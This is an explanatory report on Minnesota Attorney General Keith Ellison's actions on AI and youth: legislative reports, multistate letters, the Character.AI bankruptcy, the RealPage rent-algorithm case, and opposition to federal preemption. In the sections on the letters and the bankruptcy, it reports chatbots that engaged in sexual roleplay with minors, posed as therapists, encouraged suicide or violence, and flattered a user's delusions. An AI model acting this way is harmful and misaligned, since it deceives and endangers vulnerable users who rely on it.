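# Keith Ellison on AI harms to young people and state AI laws

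## Keith Ellison's office and its two reports on technology and young people

Keith Ellison is the Attorney General of Minnesota, the state's chief legal officer. He worked as a lawyer in Minneapolis, served in the Minnesota House of Representatives and then represented the state's 5th district in Congress, according to MPR News' *Keith Ellison wins Democratic nomination in Minnesota attorney general race* (2026). He had served six terms in Congress when voters elected him attorney general in November 2018, according to the University of Minnesota Libraries' *Attorney General, 2018 Election*, and he took office in January 2019. He belongs to the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), the Minnesota branch of the Democrats. He won re-election in 2022 by 0.84 percentage points, the second-closest general election for the office in the state's history, according to the University of Minnesota Libraries'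 *Attorney General, 2022 Election*. In November 2026 he beat the Republican Ron Schutz with 54 percent of the vote. From January the DFL will also hold the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, according to MPR News' *Attorney General Ellison talks about agenda after 'blue wave'* (2026).

A state attorney general enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law, so he can sue a company for deceptive or unfair practices without waiting for a new statute. He also defends the state's laws when someone challenges them, whether or not he would have written them that way. He can sue the federal government, which Ellison has done more than 70 times over President Trump's policies, according to CBS News' *Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison says, after midterm win, he'll keep battling*. He can advise the legislature but has no vote in it.

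Attorneys general often act together, for example by signing a multistate letter. Such a letter has no legal force, but its signatories can follow it with lawsuits. The main outside threat to this kind of work is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter and the state can no longer enforce its law.

### Two reports for the legislature

Ellison's most detailed work on AI is in two reports that the Minnesota Legislature requested. In 2023 the legislature directed his office to evaluate how technology companies and their products affect mental health, especially children's, to review consumer-protection laws tried elsewhere, and to recommend policy. A one-time grant let the office hire Ravi Iyer, an academic psychologist who had spent more than four years at Meta working on Facebook's effects on society and who now manages the Neely Center, an institute for ethical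 leadership at the University of Southern California. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office published its *Report on Emerging Technology and Its Effects on Youth Well-Being* in 2024. The legislature then asked for a second volume, which the office published under the same title in 2025, again with Iyer's help.

Much of the thinking in both reports is Iyer's. Ellison wrote in the first foreword that the report would not have been possible without Iyer's ideas, research and writing, and the recommendations draw openly on a design code for social media from Iyer's own center. Ellison speaks for himself in the forewords and press releases, and his tone is angrier. In his office's *Attorney General Ellison releases report on social media and AI's effect* (2024), he complained of companies with "nearly unfettered access to our kids". The foreword compares them to tobacco companies, but he thought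 the new products were worse because software can learn each user's habits and adapt, becoming more addictive to that person over time.

### How the reports tie harms to design

The central idea is deceptive patterns, design features that lead users into choices they would not otherwise make. The 2024 report calls these "dark patterns", the term the Federal Trade Commission uses. The office sorted young people's bad experiences online into seven categories, from bullying to algorithmic bias, and tried to name the features responsible for each.

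Engagement-based optimization, which ranks content by how long it keeps people using a product, can contribute to bullying. Platforms often treat comments as a sign of engagement, and quarrels draw comments, so a feed that rewards comments will spread quarrels. A 2021 Meta survey found that 10.8 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had been bullied in the previous seven days and 27.2 percent had witnessed bullying. Among Instagram users of all ages, the figures were 8.1 and 28.3 percent. The office took these numbers from the complaint in a lawsuit against Meta that Minnesota had joined, so they are Meta's data as selected by a plaintiff.

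The most concrete account in either report is of sextortion, in which a scammer obtains intimate photos and then demands money. The scammer poses as a young woman and sends friend requests in bulk, which is possible because the platform's rate limits (caps on how many actions a user may take in a given period) are very high. When a boy accepts, the scammer can see his friend list, which is visible by default, and can target those friends or threaten to send them the pictures. The 2025 report counts at least 20 documented cases in which the boy killed himself. For unwanted contact in general, it cites a study of Utah adolescents in which 26 percent had been drawn into an unwanted conversation and 17 percent had encountered a stranger who tried to meet them in person. In Meta's internal research, which the *Wall Street Journal* obtained, one in eight Instagram users under 16 reported unwanted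 sexual advances.

The office blamed overuse on infinite scroll, autoplaying videos, and notifications. In a 2024 study of Minnesota college students, 52 percent reported a problem with excessive computer or internet use, and about half of those said it hurt their academic performance. The nonprofit Common Sense Media found that young participants received a median of 237 notifications a day. It also found that 59 percent used their phones between midnight and 5 a.m. on school nights, though the median time was 20 minutes.

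In both volumes, the office raised the objection that researchers disagree about whether technology is good or bad for people on average. It replied that products and people vary so much that the average may be the wrong thing to look at. That reply seems right, if limited, because an app that helps some teenagers and hurts others can have an average effect near zero while leaving many worse off. In an example of such a split from the 2025 volume, LGBTQ+ youth report seeing more comments that affirm their identities than their peers do, and also more hostile ones. The office also drew an analogy to cars, noting that nobody had to prove cars were bad on balance before requiring safer ones.

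Once the average effect is set aside, the office's case depends on showing that particular features cause particular harms, and the office wrote that it could "demonstrate causality" for every category. Surveys can show that an experience is common, but not that a feature caused it. Classmates who bullied a 13-year-old on Instagram this week might otherwise have done so at school. Experiments provide stronger evidence. In a test called Project Daisy, Instagram hid like counts for a random sample of users and found that visible counts raised negative social comparison by 2 percent. This effect is causal but small, and it concerns a feeling rather than a diagnosis. Reporting on Facebook's internal tests likewise links weaker rewards for comments to less bullying. A Canadian children's hospital found that cutting young people's social media use improved their body image, but that experiment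 tested the amount of use, not any particular feature. For infinite scroll and autoplay, the office relied mostly on a former executive's statements, on psychologists who connect such features to dopamine, and on what teenagers say about themselves.

Some of the survey figures are also described inconsistently. The 2025 volume cites Pew for the figure that 46 percent of teenagers had experienced cyberbullying, but a graphic on the same page labels the 46 percent as teenagers who had witnessed bullying within seven days. A figure of 72 percent appears once as the share of youth who feel manipulated by deceptive patterns and once as the share of teenagers who believe that technology companies manipulate users into spending more time on their devices. A teenager could easily believe that companies manipulate users without feeling manipulated personally.

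Platforms constantly run experiments on their users, and Ellison's office sensibly proposed a law requiring them to publish the results that bear on harm.

### Lessons from earlier laws, and the recommendations

Both reports review what other governments had tried and favor regulating design over content, partly for practical reasons. After Britain adopted a design code for children, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, and TikTok and Instagram blocked strangers from contacting teenagers by default. This shows that such laws change products, but the office did not establish whether British teenagers are happier as a result. Settings that users must find for themselves do little by comparison. When Instagram let users hide like counts, 0.72 percent did.

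The other reason is constitutional. Federal judges had repeatedly blocked state laws, including California's version of the British code, on the ground that they regulated speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on content moderation, the Supreme Court treated curating a feed as expression but left room for rules on functions that are not expressive. The office concluded that laws on function should survive, but cautioned that nobody yet knew which features a court would consider expressive. It therefore advised legislators to write bills so that if a judge struck down one part, the rest could stand.

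Ellison's office declined to recommend statewide age limits for social media, partly because judges had blocked such laws in Ohio and Arkansas. Courts have since ruled both for and against state restrictions. Bissell's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors* describes a preliminary injunction from February 2026, a court order blocking the law while the case is pending. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors, as Mike Masnick reported disapprovingly on the blog Techdirt.

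Six recommendations run through both volumes:

- Ban deceptive patterns, with private settings by default, limits on engagement-based optimization, and rate limits based on what ordinary users need.
- Make platforms disclose their product experiments.
- Let families mark a phone or computer as a minor's, so that apps receive the signal without collecting identity documents.
- Survey users regularly about their experiences on each platform.
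- Require platforms to work with one another, so that people can leave one without losing their friends.
- Limit and teach technology use in schools.

The proposal on ranking changed the most between the two reports. In 2024 the office wanted to stop platforms from optimizing "sensitive" content for engagement. A like would count as a sign that a user wanted more, but a view or comment would not, since people also watch and comment on things they dislike. It was hard to decide which content was sensitive. By 2025 the office preferred to restrict the personal data that a ranking system may use, following laws in New York and California, because a rule about data looks more like a rule about function.

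Legislators had told the office they did not want Minnesota to act alone, so the second volume came with six model bills that any state could adopt. The longest would ban infinite scroll, autoplay, streaks, badges and visible like counts for "protected users", meaning known minors and anyone else who asks for the protection. Another would fund the surveys with a 5 percent tax on large companies' digital advertising revenue.

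### AI moves from forecast to harm

The office's 2024 report discussed AI at the end, in a section on likely effects. The office expected AI to help small groups of malicious people target others. It noted that under 20 percent of people used generative AI, and that few of those users turned to it for companionship. The report also mentioned students who had already made fake nude photos of classmates.

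A year later the office wrote that "we no longer have to speculate about potential harms". Ellison said in *Attorney General Ellison releases report on AI and social media's effects* (2025) that no parent would willingly sign a child up to be "a guinea pig for tech companies". The office cited Common Sense Media's finding that 70 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 18 had used generative AI and 24 percent used chatbots at least several times a week. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, 40 percent of students knew of deepfakes circulating at school. A deepfake is fabricated audio, image or video that a reasonable person would take for real. The office also cited a Florida teenager who killed himself after a sexualized relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and a Belgian man who died after a chatbot reportedly encouraged his suicide.

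The evidence of harm is stronger for images than for chatbots. Making a sexual deepfake of a classmate harms her, which is clear without a study of average effects. For chatbots, the office had usage figures and a few terrible cases, which establish that the danger is real but not how often it occurs. The office acknowledged studies suggesting that chatbots could benefit people overall, and said that long-term damage to social skills may arise.

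The report's AI proposals are short and appear mainly in Recommendation VII. The first is an age limit for chatbots capable of sensitive or personal conversation, which would seem to cover almost any general-purpose chatbot. This seems inconsistent with the office's reluctance to set age limits for social media. The second is a set of limits on chatbot design to keep vulnerable people from mistaking a chatbot for a human. The office argued that an on-screen notice is not enough because a lonely user may ignore it and respond to how lifelike the chatbot seems. However, the office did not name the features it would limit, which makes this the weakest part of the plan by its own advice about vague statutes.

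There is no model bill for chatbots. The office hoped that AI companies would use the device-based age signal to keep minors off their chatbots. But the model bill on devices only requires developers to use the signal to comply with laws that already apply to them. If no law bars a 14-year-old from using a chatbot, the company can decide whether to act on the signal.

The executive summary includes a ban on experimenting on young people with high-risk AI systems, but the ban is missing from Recommendation VII. The summary does not define "high-risk." The model bill on deceptive patterns contains a milder measure, a duty to publish the design and results of any product experiment on 1,000 or more users where the outcome could relate to a bad experience.

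The office was far more specific about non-consensual imagery. Its model is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects a person's voice and likeness. The Minnesota draft would let people sue anyone who knowingly uses their likeness without consent for commercial, deceptive or sexual purposes, and would make sexual use a crime. It would also apply to anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce such likenesses. That clause would plainly cover an app built only to undress people in photos, but it might not cover a general image generator that can do the same on request.

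### What Minnesota enacted

At least three of the recommendations have counterparts in Minnesota law. A 2024 bill mirrored much of the first volume, and the legislature passed its transparency provisions, including the disclosure of product experiments, with effect from July 2025. It also required schools to adopt cellphone policies, leaving the details to each district, where the office would have preferred a full-day ban. The third counterpart is the state's ban on nudification, the use of software to add realistic intimate body parts to an image of an identifiable person. (Minnesota's law against election deepfakes is older than either report.)

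The legislature also passed a law in 2025 that the office had not recommended, requiring social media platforms to show users a mental-health warning label. The law shares the reports' purpose but not their method, since a label is a message, and the office had warned that rules about messages would attract lawsuits. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued Ellison in April 2026, arguing that the law forces platforms to express "the government's preferred message" (MPR News, 2026). The law was on hold on July 1, when it was due to take effect, according to Hoggard (2026), in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*. In August Ellison's office was still asking the judge to dismiss the case. Its brief, *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), opens with the tobacco comparison from his 2024 foreword, which it uses as a legal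 argument.

The nudification ban is also on hold. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked it in October 2026 after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

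## Letters and lawsuits against technology companies

Two of Minnesota's newer technology laws are on hold, but Ellison's office can still use older consumer protection, product liability, privacy and antitrust laws, and can threaten to use criminal law. Most of these laws predate chatbots. Ellison's office and its allies in other states argue that they still apply, because a company may not use software to do what it may not do through its employees.

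### Two letters to chatbot companies

Attorneys general made that argument most bluntly in two multistate letters in 2025. 44 of them sent the first on August 25, and the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) lists thirteen addressees, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and makers of companion chatbots such as Character Technologies and Replika. Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina led the effort, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office lists Minnesota among the states that joined.

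The attorneys general were responding to a leaked Meta policy document that Reuters had described earlier that month. Its examples of acceptable chats with children included "conversations that are romantic or sensual", Quartz reported. The attorneys general also cited reports that Meta chatbots with celebrity voices, including Kristen Bell's, had engaged in sexual roleplay with accounts labeled as underage. According to PPC Land, they also mentioned two lawsuits. The plaintiffs in one allege that a sexualized chatbot steered a teenager toward suicide, and those in the other allege that a Character.AI chatbot hinted to a teenager that he should kill his parents.

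The attorneys general wrote that such conduct "appears to be prohibited by our respective criminal laws" and that it "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine." The moral claim is persuasive, but prosecuting a company on that basis would be harder. Serious crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and a court is unlikely to find either in a chatbot, so a prosecutor would have to show what people at the company knew. The Meta document is important here because it suggests that staff had considered these conversations and approved them. Meta said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that it had removed them.

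The attorneys general were vague about what they wanted the companies to do. They told them to "err on the side of child safety", according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys General warn tech giants not to harm kids with AI*, and to exercise judgment when reviewing policies like Meta's.

The December letter was far more specific and dealt with "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Forty-two attorneys general sent it to the same thirteen addressees, this time led by Pennsylvania, Massachusetts, West Virginia and New Jersey. Inside Investigator, a Connecticut news site, lists Minnesota among the signers. The attorneys general called an output sycophantic if it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by flattering users, validating their doubts or fueling their anger. They called it delusional if it was "either false or likely to mislead the user". That definition covers every factual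 mistake a chatbot makes, including those that break no law.

The attorneys general cited the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, who killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her family sued OpenAI and Microsoft the same week, alleging that ChatGPT had agreed with Soelberg that people were trying to assassinate him and had supplied technical details of imaginary surveillance. The attorneys general also cited the death of a New Jersey resident, the suicides of teenagers in Florida and California, and hospitalizations for psychosis, according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix 'Delusion' Outputs by Chatbots* (2025). If the chat logs are as her family describes, they show that the chatbot reinforced Soelberg's delusion, but they cannot show alone what he would have done without it. Ellison's two reports have the same difficulty in establishing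 causes.

The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) summarized the signers' civil legal theories: companies must warn users of risks and must not market defective products, and sycophantic outputs may count as "dark patterns". Ellison's 2024 report had used that term for infinite scroll and default settings, and applying it to flattery is a stretch. Flattery may well keep someone chatting, but a state would have to prove that it did and that the product was designed to work that way. The duty to warn seems easier to enforce, since the dispute would be over what the company knew and what it told people. The attorneys general also noted that encouraging someone to commit a crime or coercing someone into suicide is a criminal offense in many states.

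They asked each company to adopt policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, test its models for safety, warn users, put safety ahead of profit, let third parties audit the models, and have a procedure for recalling a harmful one. The recall demand is more practical than it sounds. A carmaker has to get each vehicle back from its owner, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can withdraw a model from everyone at once. (It has no such power over a model that people have already downloaded.)

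The companies had until January 16, 2026 to commit to changes and arrange meetings. Kentucky's attorney general, who had signed both letters, sued Character.AI on January 8.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company runs Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbot "characters", including cartoon figures, celebrities and supposed therapists. Two days later, 40 attorneys general, including Ellison, filed a notice with the bankruptcy court. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), from Ellison's office, summarizes allegations that the chatbots posed as adults and licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualized and violent conduct, and encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes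 and hide content from their parents.

Several states had been investigating Character.AI since a 2024 lawsuit over a boy's suicide, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). That lawsuit appears to be the Florida case that Ellison's office cited in its 2025 report. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states negotiated with the company over safety terms but could not reach agreement before it filed for bankruptcy, and only Kentucky had sued by then. The bankruptcy gave the other states another way to seek protections, because a company in Chapter 11 needs a judge's approval to sell its main assets, and anyone with an interest in the sale can ask the judge to attach conditions.

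The company's most sensitive asset is the text of users' conversations and audio calls with the chatbots, including what they disclosed about their mental health. It also holds behavioral data, device identifiers and subscribers' payment details. By March 2025 users had opened more than 21.6 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million for which they gave an age under 18. Removing names would not necessarily make the data anonymous. The attorneys general argued that a long chat history can contain enough about a person's job, home and location to identify them.

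They wanted any buyer to accept conditions of two kinds. Some concern the product:

- checks on age that do not rely only on the birthdate a user types in;
- limits on open-ended chats with minors;
- safeguards for users in crisis;
- removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- no misleading claims about safety or about whether a character is human.

The others concern data. The buyer would need a privacy program and could train models on chats only in ways that consumers and parents had validly consented to. All users would get a chance to delete their data before the sale.

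In 2025, Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended chats. The attorneys general replied that the restriction applied only to minors the company had correctly identified, did not cover a feature called Stories, and was voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it. The last point is the best argument for court-ordered conditions.

At first the states got little of what they asked for. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the judge indicated on October 30 that he would overrule their objections to the rules for the sale, and that the draft contract the company filed on November 5 contained none of their conditions. On November 14 the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed one day earlier, as the opening bidder for the platform. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction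 chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder offered $10 million and that the agreement did not restrict what it could do with users' data.

On November 23, forty-two attorneys general, again including Ellison, asked the judge to reject the terms and the bidder, and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). They argued that federal law forbids companies from sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. They also quoted Character.AI's privacy policy, in which the company told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." States had separately objected to a second deal, in which Disney would license some of the company's technology,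 according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

The privacy policy may help them less than that quotation suggests. The attorneys general had reserved the right to ask for a consumer privacy ombudsman, but Bot Mutiny pointed out that this safeguard applies only when a company has promised not to transfer users' data, and that Character.AI's policy contains no such promise.

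According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge let Smirks and Pangs open the auction on condition that it name its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Smirks and Pangs then won with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won its license for $20 million. Character.ai announced both results on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It denied selling user data to a data buyer, saying that Smirks and Pangs would keep running the platform and users would keep their accounts and chat histories. It also said that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data.

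That exclusion meets much of what the states asked for, but it leaves two gaps. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still be listed as an adult in the company's records. The attorneys general had warned in October that such errors were likely because the company had no adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025. The exclusion, on its plain wording, also does not cover someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 in 2023 and is now an adult, although the states had objected to the sale of any chats that users created as minors. Adults' conversations about suicide or eating disorders would transfer too. The judge is due to consider both sales at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31.

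### Suits over addictive design

In its cases against social media companies, Ellison's office claims that addictive design is itself unlawful, whatever the posts contain. It joined other states in suing Meta in October 2023 for knowingly building features to addict young people to Facebook and Instagram. In August 2025 it sued TikTok on its own in a Minnesota court over design features that it says exploit young people's developing brains, and over virtual currencies in TikTok's livestreams, which it calls an unlicensed money-transmission business. TikTok asked the court to dismiss the case, citing the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. In March 2026 Judge Sullivan refused, reasoning that the state was challenging "how the app's features are designed to facilitate known harm" rather than specific content,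 according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). The office had recommended the same distinction between function and content to legislators in its reports. But a judge deciding such a motion assumes that the state's factual claims are true, so the office still has to prove that the features cause harm. Its next step is to obtain evidence from TikTok. The distinction would be harder to draw for a chatbot, because the sentences it produces are both the company's product and the source of the harm.

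### RealPage and rent-setting software

The office's antitrust case over algorithms has gone further, though it does not involve children. In August 2024 Ellison joined the US Justice Department and seven other states in suing RealPage in federal court in North Carolina. RealPage is a Texas company whose software helps landlords set rents. In *Attorney General Ellison sues RealPage for algorithmic pricing scheme that harms renters* (2024), he blamed high prices on "corporate greed", which is a broader charge than the plaintiffs need to prove.

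They allege that competing landlords give RealPage private information about their actual rents and lease terms. RealPage uses the pooled information to train and run its pricing software, which recommends a rent to each landlord. The software has an "auto accept" function, and RealPage's pricing advisers monitor whether landlords follow its recommendations. RealPage also trained landlords to offer fewer discounts, such as a free month. One executive told a landlord that competitors' data might allow it to raise a rent by $50 instead of $10.

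An example with invented numbers shows how pooled data can raise rents even if the landlords never speak. Landlords A and B each own 100 similar apartments and can charge $1,500 a month or cut to $1,400. If both charge $1,500, each fills 90 apartments. If only one cuts, it fills all 100 and the other fills 80. If both cut, each fills 93. Their monthly income would be:

| | B charges $1,500 | B charges $1,400 |
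|---|---|---|
| **A charges $1,500** | A $135,000, B $135,000 | A $120,000, B $140,000 |
| **A charges $1,400** | A $140,000, B $120,000 | A $130,200, B $130,200 |

A and B each earn more that month by cutting the rent, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut, and renters pay $1,400. Each landlord makes $4,800 a month less than if both had kept the rent up, which is how competition is supposed to work.

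The temptation to cut rent depends on how long the rival takes to notice. A free month that appears in no public listing could stay secret for a while. If B needs six months to find out, A gains $5,000 a month, or $30,000 in total. But if both landlords send their signed leases to the same program, it detects A's discount almost immediately and recommends a matching cut to B the next month. A gains $5,000 once, then loses $4,800 in every month that both rents stay low, so after two such months A is worse off than if it had never cut. When the program recommends $1,500 to both, each therefore has good reason to accept. Renters pay $100 a month more, and six more apartments stay empty.

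Landlords may legally arrive at the same price independently, so the plaintiffs must show an agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. They argue that the landlords' arrangements with RealPage amount to one, because each landlord gave the company its data knowing that the software would use it to advise competitors, and expecting to benefit from competitors' data in return. They also allege that landlords discussed rents, pricing strategies and software settings directly with one another, which would be a more familiar kind of collusion. Under Section 2, they claim that RealPage, with about 80 percent of the market for this kind of software, has unlawfully maintained a monopoly. More landlords bring more data, which makes the product harder for an honest competitor to match.

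The natural defense is that landlords can reject the suggested rents and so still set their own prices. A program with good market data can also recommend lowering a rent that is too high. The strength of this defense will depend largely on how often landlords overrode the software, and the auto-accept function, the advisers and some of the internal documents weaken it. One landlord wrote of RealPage's use of subscribers' data, "That's classic price fixing", though the plaintiffs chose that quotation and a landlord's opinion does not settle the legal question.

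The Justice Department settled with RealPage in November 2025, but the ten states then in the case, including Minnesota, were not part of the deal, Fortune (2025) reported. Basel Musharbash, an antitrust lawyer, said the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy", according to Common Dreams. Minneapolis had already banned algorithmic rent-fixing by ordinance after the lawsuit became public, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis rent price-fixing lawsuit settlement proposed by DOJ*.

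Minnesota and eight other states have settled with two of the landlords that the plaintiffs added to the suit in January 2025. Greystar, the country's largest landlord, agreed in November 2025 to pay the states $7 million, including about $483,000 for Minnesota, according to *Attorney General Ellison announces $7 million settlement with nation's largest landlord* (2025). LivCor agreed in June 2026 to pay the same total, including $582,746.80 for Minnesota, according to *Attorney General Ellison announces $7 million settlement with property management company, LivCor* (2026).

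These sums are small. Greystar manages nearly 950,000 apartments, so its one-time payment to the states came to a little over $7 per apartment. The shares also don't show how much renters lost in each state. Connecticut received $486,759 from LivCor although none of the affected apartments were there, according to figures that Multifamily Dive compiled. The restrictions on conduct matter more. Both landlords agreed to stop using software that recommends rents based on competitors' private data, to stop sharing such data with competitors, and to accept a court-appointed monitor if they use an outside pricing algorithm that isn't certified under the settlement. When Ellison announced the LivCor deal, the states were still suing RealPage and three landlords, Camden, Pinnacle and Willow Bridge. Greystar and LivCor had both promised to cooperate with the states against them.

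## Opposing federal limits on state AI laws

Much of this enforcement relies on state law. Since 2025, members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, and Ellison has signed four multistate letters opposing preemption. In the first two, he and his allies mainly asked Congress not to interfere with state laws. By the fourth, they wanted Congress to act soon to regulate AI development.

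### The ten-year moratorium

On May 13, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee passed a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. Republicans had put it in the budget bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. Under the text that Fortune (2025) quoted, no state or political subdivision could enforce "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still pass such laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, but would have had little reason to. The ban might also have stopped Minneapolis, as a political subdivision, from enforcing its ordinance against rent-setting algorithms, if a judge counted that software as an automated decision system.

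Forty attorneys general objected in a letter on May 16. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025) lists Minnesota among the signatories, and the group included Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia. They called it "irresponsible" to stop all state action while Congress "fails to act in this area", according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. They also expected new problems during the ten-year ban, "many unforeseeable today", which was reasonable given that ChatGPT was then two and a half years old.

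House Republicans narrowed the text before the floor vote. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the new version covered AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. The commerce wording excluded very little, because almost every commercial chatbot is offered across state lines. The criminal exemption mattered more, because it would have let a state prosecute someone under a criminal deepfake law, though not enforce a purely civil one.

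Supporters and opponents also disagreed about whether the moratorium would block older, general laws. One defender told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the provision did not affect a state's "generally applicable law" on privacy or children's online safety. Tennessee's Republican attorney general disputed this, citing the moratorium's broad definitions. The question mattered a lot to Ellison because his office's cases against technology companies rely heavily on general consumer-protection law. If the defender was right, Minnesota could still have sued a chatbot company for deceiving people, but could not have enforced a civil law written specifically for chatbots.

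The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, so one vote changed from yes to no would have defeated it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she would have voted no had she known about the moratorium, according to GovTech's *State AI Regulation Ban Faces Bipartisan Resistance in Minnesota*, a reprint of a Minnesota Star Tribune article.

Senators softened the moratorium by making it a condition of federal broadband money. Critics replied that California, with a budget of about $327 billion, could give up its $1.9 billion in broadband funds and keep its AI laws. A later version cut the ban to five years. EPIC, a privacy nonprofit, said that version could block laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act if they put a "disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Ellison's office had used that act as the model for its own draft law on voice and likeness, so Minnesota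 would have had to argue over what "disproportionate" meant before it could rely on a similar law.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Applauds Removal of AI Regulatory Moratorium* (2025) credits the attorneys general's letter with explaining why states "cannot wait 10 years to enforce our AI laws". Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium three days after the vote, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The question was less settled than the margin suggests, because the 99 must have included senators who had backed earlier versions of the moratorium, and Republicans revived the idea within five months.

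### The defense bill and the executive order

On November 18, 2025, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in a social media post. He asked Congress to block state AI laws through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress passes that bill nearly every year, so it is a convenient place to add measures that might fail alone.

A week later, 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders, asking them to "not inject an AI moratorium" into it, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Minnesota signed again, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. New York, North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire led the effort. Six states that had signed in May did not sign this letter, including Arkansas, Virginia and Colorado, while Idaho and the Northern Mariana Islands joined. Florida signed neither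 letter, but its Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, publicly rejected the ban, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General*.

Congress dropped the ban from the defense bill in December. Days later, on December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A president cannot override state laws alone, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb explained in *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025). Trump instead told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Secretary to publish an evaluation of the state laws that conflict with his aims, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. Axios also predicted in *Trump's attack on state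 AI guardrails won't stop Minn. lawmakers* (2025) that the administration would make some federal grants depend on compliance.

Minnesota legislators from both parties told reporters they would carry on. Erin Maye Quade, a DFL state senator, had introduced bills to ban conversational chatbots for minors, block nudification apps and require companies to disclose when a customer is talking to an AI. Each bill had a co-author from the other party. The order has affected Ellison's office mainly in court, where the Justice Department has made a filing in xAI's case against Minnesota's nudification ban.

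### The case for a single national rule

Most of the state laws in dispute do not require companies to seek approval, though Trump argued that a company cannot "get 50 Approvals every time they want to do something". Minnesota, for example, does not require a permit to release a chatbot. The attorneys general's examples are mainly bans and disclosure rules, such as bans on explicit deepfakes and requirements to tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

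The underlying complaint about cost is stronger. A company has to find out what each state prohibits, and a small company has to read the same statutes as Google. If keeping up with one state's AI rules cost $20,000 a year (an invented figure), keeping up with all fifty states' rules would cost $1 million, which might put a ten-person startup out of business but would barely affect Google. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* names OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as supporters of national standards. Most of them can afford to comply with fifty sets of rules, but those rules can still hurt their small competitors more.

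Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the moratorium's best-known advocate in the House, cited 1,000 AI bills pending in state legislatures. Most bills never become law, so the number overstates the burden. He was also speaking about federal agencies that want to use AI nationwide, but the moratorium would have covered everyone.

Supporters also argue that AI is interstate commerce. "AI doesn't understand state borders", said Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, but it does not require Congress to block state laws, and states regulate many products that cross their borders. Moreno's practical point is stronger than his constitutional one. A company can show a different notice to users in Minnesota, but it cannot cheaply train a separate model for them, so a state that regulates how developers train models regulates them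 everywhere.

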